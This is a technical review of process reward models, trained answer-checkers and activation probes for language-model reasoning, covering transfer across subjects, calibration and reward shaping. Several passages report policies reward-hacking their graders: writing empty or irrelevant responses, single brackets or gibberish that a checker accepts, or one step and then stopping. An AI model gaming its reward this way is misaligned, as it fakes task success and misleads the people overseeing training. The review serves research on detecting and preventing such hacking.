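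The minimum rule doesn't prevent that late failure, in which the policy writes an empty response or something irrelevant such as "Happy Birthday." A step-by-step PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so the PRM can't penalize a solution for stopping too soon. Tiwari and colleagues also scored solutions by their lowest-scoring step, and their Qwen run failed in almost the same way.

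### Adding checked answers

Checking the final answer penalizes a policy for not solving the problem, which these PRMs don't do. Cheng and colleagues trained their policies with PRM scores on all the training problems and answer checks on a random tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks for the best checkpoint from each run, so the figures for PRM scores alone don't reflect the later collapse.

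| Policy | Before training | PRM scores only | Checked answers only | PRM scores, plus answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training on checked answers for every problem, and runs that used PRM scores reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% as many steps. Combining the two did best for all three policies. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat checked answers by 5.0 points, but 4.5 of those points come from one 40-problem competition set, where it solved nine more problems. The gains with the other two policies are smaller but spread over more benchmarks.

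Whether checking 10% of problems is enough should depend on how much the PRM overrates the hack. Suppose a policy solves 70% of problems and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer that is checked. It can't tell which problems will be checked, so if it switches to empty responses, it loses about 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 per problem. The switch lowers its total reward if the PRM scores empty responses 0.03 above the policy's usual solutions, but raises it if the difference is 0.15.

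This may explain why the remedy failed in a rerun with other PRMs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used the same training code and also started from PRM800K, but built its PRMs on a general 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The PRM trained on human labels gave empty responses a reward of about 0.65. All three policies hacked it, even with checked answers for 10% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so within 50 steps. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hacking began earlier with the checked answers than without them.

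A second PRM in that experiment was trained on a language model's judgments of the same solutions, without human labels. Both mathematics policies completed all 532 training steps with it and showed no signs of hacking. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 52.6% when trained on checked answers alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 47.3%, compared with 43.2%. The third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked this PRM after about 100 training steps, though less crudely. It wrote one correct opening step, such as splitting an equation into its two cases, and stopped.

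The labels seem to determine which hack a policy finds. When the researchers trained another PRM by the ordinary method on labels from the unsupervised PRM, empty responses no longer worked, and the policy put its entire solution into one long step. This evidence comes from a single policy. It is also unclear why human labels led to worse behavior here than in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where a PRM built on a different model lasted 270 training steps.

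A better ability to find errors doesn't explain the difference in robustness. The unsupervised PRM averages an F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained, yet it lasted longer in training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Another remedy is to keep retraining the PRM on what the policy currently writes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PRIME that does this with checked final answers, which keeps the PRM calibrated to the current policy. In the invented table, the empty sentence would get a label of 0 as soon as the policy began to write it, and its score would fall. PRIME doesn't help in subjects where nobody can check the final answer, because its labels come from those checks.

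### Trained answer-checkers

Checking a final answer can also require a learned model, because the same answer can be written in many forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that hand-written rules rejected about 14% of correct mathematics answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to compare answers with the reference. On answers the rules had rejected, training raised the model's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

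The more accurate checker did worse as a training reward. After about 450 steps, the policy learned to get answers accepted by writing a single bracket or a long run of gibberish, and accuracy later collapsed. Accuracy peaked at 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone. When the checker was the same language model without the extra training, the policy reached 57.3% and showed no hacking, although this checker also accepted many nonsense answers in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit it.

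Both of these checkers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A third checker, which gave its verdict directly, rejected nearly all the nonsense answers, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgments throughout training. This difference is a reason for caution about Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that generative PRMs could solve the problem of empty responses. A generative PRM might detect that a solution is missing, but a policy could also learn to manipulate the reasoning that the PRM writes before its verdict.

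## Methods that aim at wider transfer

Some newer PRMs help choose answers in subjects outside their training data, but the evidence comes mostly from small test sets and from solutions generated by conventional models. Researchers have changed how a PRM produces its assessments, what it is trained to assess and where its labels come from.

### Writing out a check before scoring

A generative PRM writes a critique, which becomes part of the input for its score, as Zheng and colleagues describe. To check the earlier claim that a spoken agreement to buy rolls can't be binding, it might write "Most ordinary contracts don't have to be in writing" and then "A sale of rolls is an ordinary contract." With those sentences in its input, the model can easily reject the claim. An ordinary PRM has to connect the rule to the sale in a single pass, which training on mathematics may not have taught it to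 do.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, turned open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters into verifiers with very little training. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept 1,000 checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label. These cover about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the dataset. The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, writes its check and then answers the question "Is the solution correct?" Its score is

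P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)].

Much of the training's benefit may come from teaching the model to finish. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model gave no valid verdict on 13% of the OlympiadBench solutions, often because it looped or ran out of space. Training cut that to 2% and raised F1 from 72.8 to 87.3. (These F1 scores aren't comparable with the earlier ProcessBench figures, because the model only had to accept or reject each solution, and random guessing scores 39.1.)

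Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkPRM outside mathematics on 86 physics questions from GPQA and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared it with an ordinary PRM built on the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K. ThinkPRM was 8 percentage points more accurate in physics (about seven questions) and 4.5 points more accurate in programming (about nine problems). The physics gap appeared at 32 solutions per question, where the ordinary PRM's accuracy dropped sharply.

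This comparison changes two things, because ThinkPRM writes a check and also trained on about a hundredth as many mathematics labels. When Khalifa and colleagues trained it on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, its results improved on MATH and got somewhat worse outside mathematics. Its wider transfer may therefore depend on abilities that the original reasoning model already had and that heavy training on mathematics erodes. Training an ordinary PRM on the same 8,000 labels would show how much writing the check contributes.

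For each step, *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes an analysis and a short program that tests the step, then receives the program's output before answering yes or no. For the baker's second step, the program might multiply 12 by 15 and print 180. GenPRM was trained on 23,000 examples based on MATH problems, filtered to keep those where the rollout labels agreed with QwQ-32B's verdicts.

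On ProcessBench, GenPRM averaged an F1 of 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 with eight, while a 7-billion-parameter version without written reasoning averaged 60.0. Most of the gain comes from the written analysis, since a version trained and run without programs still reached 78.8 with eight checks. But the version without written reasoning was not trained on QwQ-32B's explanations, so the gain reflects both writing out the reasoning and imitating a larger model.

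Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM only on mathematics. It helped choose among solutions by Gemma-3-12b-it, which comes from a different family than the model that wrote GenPRM's training solutions. With one check, GenPRM's F1 fell from 78.7 on GSM8K to 69.8 on Omni-MATH, a steeper decline than in the comparison given earlier. Programs would also do little to check most steps of a legal argument.

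Written checks take a lot of computation. ThinkPRM's are typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, a check has 3,000, and the policy and the verifier are the same size. Checking 16 solutions once each then takes

16 × (500 + 3,000) = 56,000 tokens,

enough to write 112 solutions and take a majority vote. With eight checks per solution, the same budget would pay for 784. Voting usually stops improving long before that, so a good verifier could still win, but a comparison at 16 solutions each favors the verifier. Khalifa and colleagues did hold the number of tokens equal when they compared ThinkPRM with an untrained judge.

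Results across more subjects are less encouraging. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with 14 subjects, a generative PRM did no better than an ordinary one on average, and only the generative ORM was clearly ahead. Khalifa and colleagues, by contrast, found that their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier did better with 65,000 written checks filtered by step labels than with 128,000 filtered only by the final verdict. These results could both hold, because Khalifa and colleagues tested with beam search on MATH problems, which depends on scores for unfinished solutions, while Lee and colleagues ranked finished ones.

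### Judging coherence instead of subject knowledge

*ContextPRM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, aims to shift the PRM's focus to the logical flow between steps, on the premise that sound transitions have much in common across subjects even though the facts differ. To score a step, the model receives only the question, the previous step and the step itself. GPT-4o mini labeled the training data, marking a step as bad if it contained an error, misread the problem, didn't follow or was irrelevant. These labels still depend partly on subject knowledge.

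The training solutions are those that Zeng and colleagues collected for VersaPRM. GPT-4o mini marked a step as bad in 25% of the solutions originally labeled entirely correct. *ContextPRM* presents this as a stricter standard, but some of the new labels could be mistakes.

In weighted voting on the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM gained 6.5 points over majority voting, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and 0.5 for PRMs trained on mathematics. It also gained 6.3 points in best-of-N. In mathematics, it did 2.2% worse than VersaPRM. The lead over VersaPRM may depend on the settings, because Zeng and colleagues measured a gain of 3.3 points for VersaPRM in the same nine subjects. The lead appeared only when both the labels and the input changed, and either change alone added about half a point.

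All nine subjects were in the training data, so the main result doesn't test transfer to a new subject. The paper also reports that a version trained on a single subject outside mathematics beat VersaPRM, which is better evidence of transfer. But that version's training and test data came from the same benchmark and used solutions from the same model, so it wasn't tested on a new format or another model's solutions.

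Training a reward model only for coherence would be risky, because it could reward a wrong step that follows from an earlier error. For example, if a solution falsely claims that spoken agreements aren't binding, the step "so the customer owes nothing" follows logically. Xu and colleagues had already argued that reward models reward consistency more than correctness, though their results could have other explanations. ContextPRM is partly protected because its labels penalize factual errors and its input always includes the question.

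The short input also makes contradictions between distant steps harder to detect. Suppose step 1 of a legal argument infers from two dates in the question that the buyer was a minor, but step 6 treats him as an adult. Steps 5 and 6 may fit together, so a model that doesn't receive step 1 would have to work out the buyer's age again to notice the contradiction. The labels make this harder to learn because they mark every transition after the first bad step as bad, even when the error lies outside the model's input.

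ContextPRM's published gains come from choosing among finished answers, so they don't show whether a policy trained on its scores would learn to write coherent falsehoods. A more direct test would compare how often ContextPRM detects contradictions with how often it detects false facts, when each is the only error in a solution.

### Choosing criteria for each step

*Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lets the scoring criteria vary from step to step. Its method, DG-PRM, uses a language model to compare better and worse outputs and write down why one is better. An algorithm groups these criteria into a tree, with broad ones such as accuracy above more specific ones. For each new step, the method selects the relevant criteria and scores the step on each.

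To train a policy, DG-PRM needs pairs in which one step is clearly better. It uses Pareto dominance, under which a step wins only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Take three candidate steps with invented scores:

| Step | Accuracy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.30 |

A dominates B, so they form a training pair. C is more accurate than A but less relevant, so neither dominates the other and they don't form a pair. Pairing by dominance avoids choosing arbitrary weights for the criteria, but it provides no training signal when the criteria conflict, as they do for a step that is true but doesn't help solve the problem.

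Yin and colleagues tested DG-PRM's scores on PRMBench, a set of about 6,000 mathematics problems built from PRM800K. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.5 as a plain judge and 76.5 with DG-PRM's criteria, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it rose from 52.6 to 65.2. This is a good baseline because each comparison uses the same underlying model. But the gains are in mathematics, and selecting and scoring several criteria takes more computation than making a single judgment.

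Policies trained with DG-PRM for science questions, commonsense reasoning and general conversation also reportedly improved, both on those tasks and on out-of-distribution data. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two conversation benchmarks, so a policy trained on a language model's criteria could score better there partly by matching preferences that language models share.

### Labels from formal verification

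*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a standard PRM but changes its training labels. Its method, FoVer, uses problems written in formal notation so that software can check each step. For logic problems, it uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together.

Suppose the premises are A → B, B → C and A. A model first derives B from A → B and A. Z3 tests whether the conclusion could be false while the cited premises are true:

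(¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B.

No assignment of true and false satisfies this, so the step is valid. The model then derives C but cites only B and A → B. Z3 rejects this step because A and B could be true and C false, even though C follows from the full set of premises.

Kamoi and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, to label the steps in solutions to GSM8K-style word problems. They inserted a placeholder that made Isabelle accept every step except the one under test. Steps after an error therefore get their own labels, unlike in datasets that mark all steps after the first error as wrong or omit them. The final dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong.

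The researchers then tested their PRMs on ordinary-language tasks unlike the training problems. The next table gives best-of-7 accuracy (%). Natural language inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the three puzzle tasks involve schedules, shuffled objects and sorting words.

| PRM | Natural language inference | MMLU-Pro without mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
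| Llama 3.1 8B, no PRM training | 47.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with FoVer | 55.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no PRM training | 58.4 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with FoVer | 58.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen mathematics model with PRM800K | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56.8 | 60.4 | 69.3 |

FoVer clearly helped the Llama model on inference and puzzles, which mainly test whether a conclusion follows, but it made little difference to the Qwen model. On MMLU-Pro, one model answered five fewer of 250 questions correctly with FoVer, and the other answered six more. The PRM trained on human-labeled mathematics did best there. Exact labels in formal logic may therefore teach a PRM to judge deductions without helping much in subjects such as law or history.

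Transfer from formal to ordinary mathematics is better supported. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step scored above a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for the Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the Qwen model. But training on formal proofs can make a PRM too strict. In one example, a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44, and the step's score fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

A follow-up, *VeriBound* (2026), proposes generalization bounds for PRMs trained with formal verification tools. Such bounds are upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They normally assume that the new data and the training data come from the same source, so without further assumptions they wouldn't cover a PRM trained on formal logic and applied to law.

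Planning problems with exact solutions could provide another kind of step label. If a delivery truck has limited fuel, for example, a solver can work out whether each move still leaves a route to every address. A legal move that wastes the last of the fuel would get a bad label, no matter how skilled the policy is. These labels would show whether perfect play could still succeed, so they would avoid the errors of rollouts by a weak policy. But they could overrate a step for a small model that can't complete the solution the solver found.

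A PRM trained on exact labels can still make mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM predicts whether a step is right and remains open to exploitation, while a program can check the step directly. A formal check is safer when one is available at the time of use.

### Unseen subjects, equal computation and reasoning models

A claim of wide transfer would be convincing if the test subject were absent from the PRM's training data, the PRM beat majority voting with the same amount of computation, and the solutions it scored included some by reasoning models.

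| Method | Unseen subject | Beats voting at equal computation | Solutions by reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM | Yes, physics and code | Not tested | No |
| GenPRM | No, mathematics only | Not tested | No |
| ContextPRM | Only when trained on a single subject | Not tested, but much cheaper than written checks | No |
| FoVer | Yes, several kinds of task | Not tested | Not in the main tests |

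DG-PRM is harder to classify because its main use is to train policies. Yin and colleagues used a policy distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so DG-PRM has had at least some exposure to a reasoning model's writing.

The last column matters most for current systems. Dontsov and colleagues found that a strong mathematics PRM mostly failed to help reasoning models, even in mathematics. ThinkPRM might do better because it is built on reasoning models, but Khalifa and colleagues tested it on solutions from conventional Qwen and Llama models.

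### When a score of 0.9 is right 60% of the time

A PRM that transfers poorly would do less harm if its scores reflected its uncertainty. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that PRMs can be miscalibrated, and Yang and colleagues argue that the risk grows as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

Suppose a PRM is calibrated in mathematics, but only 60% of the steps it scores at 0.9 in legal reasoning are correct. A developer who accepts those steps expects one in ten to be wrong, but four in ten are. Multiplying the scores makes the problem worse. Five such steps appear to have a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of all being correct, but if errors are independent, the true chance is 0.6⁵ = 8%.

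A small labeled sample can reveal the problem. If a lawyer checks 60 of these steps and finds 36 correct, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.06,

so the true rate is far below 0.9. The score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the observed odds are 1.5 to 1, so the developer could divide the odds by 6. If the same correction holds for other scores, 0.5 becomes 0.14.

Best-of-N with the minimum rule would make the same choices after this correction, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Weighted voting adds the scores for each answer, so its choice could change. Suppose three solutions each score 0.9 and give answer C, while six each score 0.5 and give answer F. Before the correction, F wins by 3.0 to 2.7. Afterward, C wins by 1.8 to 0.86.

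Recalibration can't add information that the scores lack. If 60% of the steps scored at 0.5 are correct, and so are 60% of the steps with another score, the right correction gives both groups 0.6, and the process reward model can no longer rank one above the other. The developer therefore needs labels across the range of scores, and probably for each new subject.

Generative PRMs also have calibration problems. Khalifa and colleagues report that the models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, partly because the probability assigned to a single word such as "yes" tends to be extreme. They also found that once a verifier judges one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject later steps. This bias would be especially harmful for recovery chains.

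Sampling several checks gives a rough measure of uncertainty, since disagreement among them suggests that the verdict is unreliable. If nine checks were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 73% of the time. GenPRM's gains from eight checks suggest that its errors in mathematics are at least partly independent. But if the underlying model has learned a false rule about contracts, all nine checks may apply it. The majority would then be no more accurate than a single check, and the developer would see all nine agree on a wrong verdict.

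## Whether a learned score can stand in for the objective

The score from a PRM or value head might match what the designers intended, match the reward used in training, or show what the trained policy is pursuing. Good evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another. It is easiest to test whether the score matches the training reward, and hardest to test whether it shows what the policy is pursuing.

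### Three claims and the evidence each needs

In the baker's problem, the designers want sound reasoning that leads to the right number of bags. The training reward might simply be 1 for the answer 10 and 0 for anything else. The trained policy might have learned to calculate carefully, or only to imitate the look of rewarded solutions.

| Claim about the score | Evidence needed | In the baker's problem |
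|---|---|---|
| It matches the designers' intention | Independent judgments of quality, on the kind of text where the score will be used | Experts agree that the high-scoring chains are sound |
| It matches the training reward | Comparison with the rewards that chains actually collect | Rollouts reach 10 bags as often as the score predicts |
| It shows what the policy pursues | The policy's behavior when reward and other aims conflict, and experiments on its internal activity | The policy still solves the problem when an empty response would score higher |

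If the training reward depends only on the final answer, a chain with two mistakes that cancel out gets full reward, though the designers would reject it. A value head that predicted reward perfectly would give that chain a high score, so accurate reward predictions don't show that the value head measures what the designers intended. If a reference answer is wrong, checking against it builds the error into the reward. When a PRM supplies the reward, its scores match the reward by definition, so the match isn't evidence that the scores are right.

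### How each model is connected to the policy

A value head predicts the reward that one particular policy will collect, so even a perfect one can't separate the policy's aims from its abilities. In the earlier invented table, the weak policy succeeded 5% of the time after the tray step and the strong policy 90%. That difference reflects skill with fractions and isn't evidence that the policies' aims differ.

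The value head often starts as a copy of the policy but is then trained as a separate network with a different loss, so it can come to represent a prefix differently from the policy. The policy doesn't need the value head to write text, and developers usually discard it after training. The value head's errors can bias the policy's updates when λ is below 1, so it does influence what the policy learns, but a record of that influence doesn't describe the policy's aims.

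A process reward model (PRM) is separate from the policy, and its errors change the policy only if developers train the policy on its scores. If they use the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, its errors affect which answer the user receives but not the policy. If the policy learned from answer checks alone, we can't infer anything about it from a PRM's preference for wordy steps.

### Different step scores can express one objective

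Two sets of step rewards can look completely different and still favor the same solutions. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each prefix and is zero once the chain has ended. Then change the reward r for each step to

r + Φ(next prefix) − Φ(prefix).

This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is called the potential. Ng and colleagues (1999) introduced it and proved that it never changes which policies are best, according to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The general version multiplies Φ(next prefix) by a discount factor, which is 1 in most training on reasoning.

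When we add up the rewards along a chain, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once. The total therefore changes by −Φ(problem), which is the same for every solution to that problem.

The next table compares a sound three-step chain with a wrong one. The potential of the problem is 0.5 in both shaped columns. After the first and second steps, the helpful potentials are 0.75 and 0.95 for the sound chain, and 0.10 and 0.05 for the wrong one. The misleading potentials are 0.10 and 0.90 for the sound chain, and 0.80 and 0.30 for the wrong one.

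| Step | Answer check only | With helpful potentials | With misleading potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| 180 − 100 = 80 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 80 ÷ 8 = 10 bags | 1 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| *Total, sound chain* | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 × 15 = 170 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| 170 − 100 = 70 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 70 ÷ 8 = 8.75, so 9 bags | 0 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| *Total, wrong chain* | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

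The sound chain beats the wrong one by exactly 1 in every column. But someone who read only the first step of each chain in the last column would conclude that the objective favors 170 over 180. A step's reward can't be interpreted without the rewards that follow it.

Misleading potentials can still do harm in practice. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but a policy trained on misleading potentials for a limited time may learn more slowly or never reach that optimum.

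PPO's one-step advantage has the same form, with the value head's prediction as the potential, so errors in later predictions cancel when λ = 1.

Raw PRM scores usually lack this form, so summing them rewards extra steps. Summing changes in the score avoids this, because later steps cancel any gain from an extra step. Φ must also be zero at the end. Otherwise, a response that stops at a score of 0.98 keeps that 0.98 as additional reward, and the best policy may be to stop early.

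Skalse and colleagues also analyze how fully different kinds of data determine a reward. Even exact totals for every possible chain wouldn't determine the step rewards, because shaping them with any potential that is zero at both the problem and the end leaves every total unchanged. Comparisons between whole chains leave at least as much undetermined. Comparisons between partial chains can in principle determine the reward for every possible step, given unlimited data from labelers whose mistakes follow a known pattern. This is an argument for step labels over outcome labels when people intend to read the individual scores. The ambiguity from shaping does no harm if the only purpose is to find the best policy.

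### Scores that agree in training can differ elsewhere

Two scoring rules can also agree on every training example but express different objectives. For example, "no step is wrong" and "the solution is sound and complete" give every solution in the training data the same score if the data contain only complete attempts. They disagree about a response that says it will solve the baker's problem and then stops, which has no wrong step but isn't a solution. Adding more complete attempts would never show which rule a PRM had learned. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on a Qwen PRM ended up writing this kind of response.

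This problem is more serious when the subject changes. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, data about whole chains don't constrain the reward for steps that can't be reached from the training problems. A prefix always includes its problem, so a chain that starts from a question about rolls and bags can't become a chain about a contract dispute. Even unlimited data on mathematics would therefore not determine the scores for legal reasoning.

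Skalse and colleagues write that there can be no guarantees when the reachable situations are very different. What the model learns then depends mostly on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend some patterns over others. Mathematics PRMs achieved gains in physics and chemistry, which shows that this tendency can be useful, but the mathematics data didn't guarantee those gains.

They also prove the stronger result that a learned reward can become essentially arbitrary after small changes in how actions affect the environment. That theorem doesn't apply to changes of subject, because adding a token has the same effect on a legal text as on a mathematical one.

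The empty response to the baker's problem is a different case. Any string of words can follow a training problem, so unlimited data would include the empty response and determine its score. It is missing because the training set has too few examples, and developers can add more by labeling what the policy currently writes. A PRM for legal reasoning, by contrast, needs labels from law or a reason to trust its inductive bias there.

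### Does a trained policy pursue its reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce a policy that pursues reward for its own sake. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His main argument is that during training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

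In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens habits such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button strengthens habits, it has no particular reason to press the button, because earlier rewards never strengthened a habit of seeking it.

Turner argues that training selects for policies that collect a lot of reward, but selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. In the baker's problem, if careful multiplication and a confident closing sentence always occur together, the reward reinforces both equally.

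Turner also rejects the common view that reward measures how good an outcome is, citing reward shaping as a prominent counterexample. The −0.40 for "12 × 15 = 180" in the table fits his point. It is part of a reward that favors the sound chain, so it can't mean the step is bad.

Others disagree about how widely this argument applies. The post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A commenter on Turner's essay agrees that trained policies probably can't be described purely as optimizing anything, but doubts the particular departures that Turner describes. The commenter notes that training typically uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward.

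Part of the disagreement is about scope. Turner limits his argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without having it plan with a model of the environment. A system that plans by searching for high scores more clearly optimizes reward. Beam search with a PRM works this way, so the combined system optimizes the PRM's score at inference, whatever its policy has learned.

Turner also says that he hadn't analyzed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. This matters for reasoning policies because the pretraining data probably includes text about reinforcement learning, so the model can already generate a thought such as "a grader will reward this" when its own reinforcement learning begins. If such thoughts lead to higher-scoring responses, training can reinforce them.

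Reward hacking alone doesn't show that a policy is optimizing for reward. A policy that answers every problem with the same empty sentence gets reward without doing the task, so on its training problems it resembles Turner's reward optimizer. But it may only have a fixed habit, since in ordinary training the PRM's scores change the policy's weights and never appear in its input.

A developer could test whether a policy pursues the score or follows a fixed habit by replacing the PRM with one that penalizes the empty sentence and describing the new scoring rule in the prompt, without further training. In the first case, the policy should change its response if it can interpret the description. In the second, it should keep writing the sentence. A developer can use a PRM's scores to see which habits training favored, but not to distinguish between these two cases.

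### Reading correctness from the policy's own activations

Researchers can also look for a score inside the policy by training a probe on its activations to predict whether an answer is right. A probe avoids one objection to value heads, because its input comes from the network that writes the text.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Anqi Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on open reasoning models, which often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. They split each reasoning chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the intermediate answer in each part. They then trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the end of each part.

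The table shows how probes for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model transferred between datasets. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The second figure is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of right answers. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
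|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, ranking held up better than calibration. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME (AUC 0.80), but its probabilities were off by 31 points on average, compared with 10 for the AIME probe. Right answers are probably rarer on AIME, which would make probabilities learned on easier problems too high. On KnowLogic, the MATH probe's AUC was 0.63, only slightly below the 0.67 of KnowLogic's own probe.

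Probes that use only the question transfer less predictably. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained one on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probe transferred to other datasets better than the baselines did, but neither it nor any baseline predicted success on GSM8K well. Since such probes can work without using the answer, part of what looks like knowledge about an answer can be knowledge about the question's difficulty.

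The results of Aojie Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, show why this matters. Their probe reached an AUC of about 0.95 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, though only 0.72 to 0.85 on held-out problems with four others. They then used it to choose among 12 solutions to each problem:

| Policy | Random choice, % | Probe's choice, % | Majority voting, % | At least one right, % |
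|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

If the probe could separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUC of 0.95, it should have come much closer to the last column. Much of its success therefore probably came from recognizing hard problems, as with PPO's value heads. Its score does partly reflect the solution itself. On 18 problems that the smaller model sometimes solved, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. With a reasoning model, the same comparison on 14 problems found no significant difference.

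Aojie Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning by changing the activations. Removing the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by at most four points. Blending the activations equally with those from a correct solution cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The blending experiment is weak evidence for this, because it altered everything in the activations, not only the error signal. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't require a causal signal, so the probe's failure at that task is evidence against its accuracy at detecting errors.

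Guowei Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report a much larger effect in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to predict success and selected the 1% of activation coordinates with the largest weights in it. They then set these coordinates to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried. Zeroing random coordinates had almost no effect. With one of those four layers altered, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while recall of facts hardly changed.

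Guowei Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the coordinates they chose may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. The contrast with factual recall could also come from the length of the responses, since a disturbance has more chances to derail a long solution than a short answer. And a policy may need these coordinates to reason even if it doesn't use them to represent a goal.

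The same coordinates tended to matter on GSM8K, MATH and a science benchmark, and in two models trained from the same base. This suggests that the probes detected something stable, although it is a different kind of transfer from accurate predictions on new data.

Two probes can also give opposite readings of the same activations. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used rollouts to sort wrong solutions from Qwen3 reasoning models. In some, one step had ended any realistic chance of recovery, while in others, which they call near misses, the policy could still have recovered at every point they tested.

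With the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final answers scored a solution with a fatal step above a near miss 76% of the time, while a probe trained partly on rollout success rates did so 40% of the time. The probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the gap. Even so, neither ordering can be assumed to be the policy's own assessment.

Their probe for final answers had an AUC of 0.81 with both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A classifier that used just 11 features of the text, such as how often the solution backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in format explained all of that accuracy.

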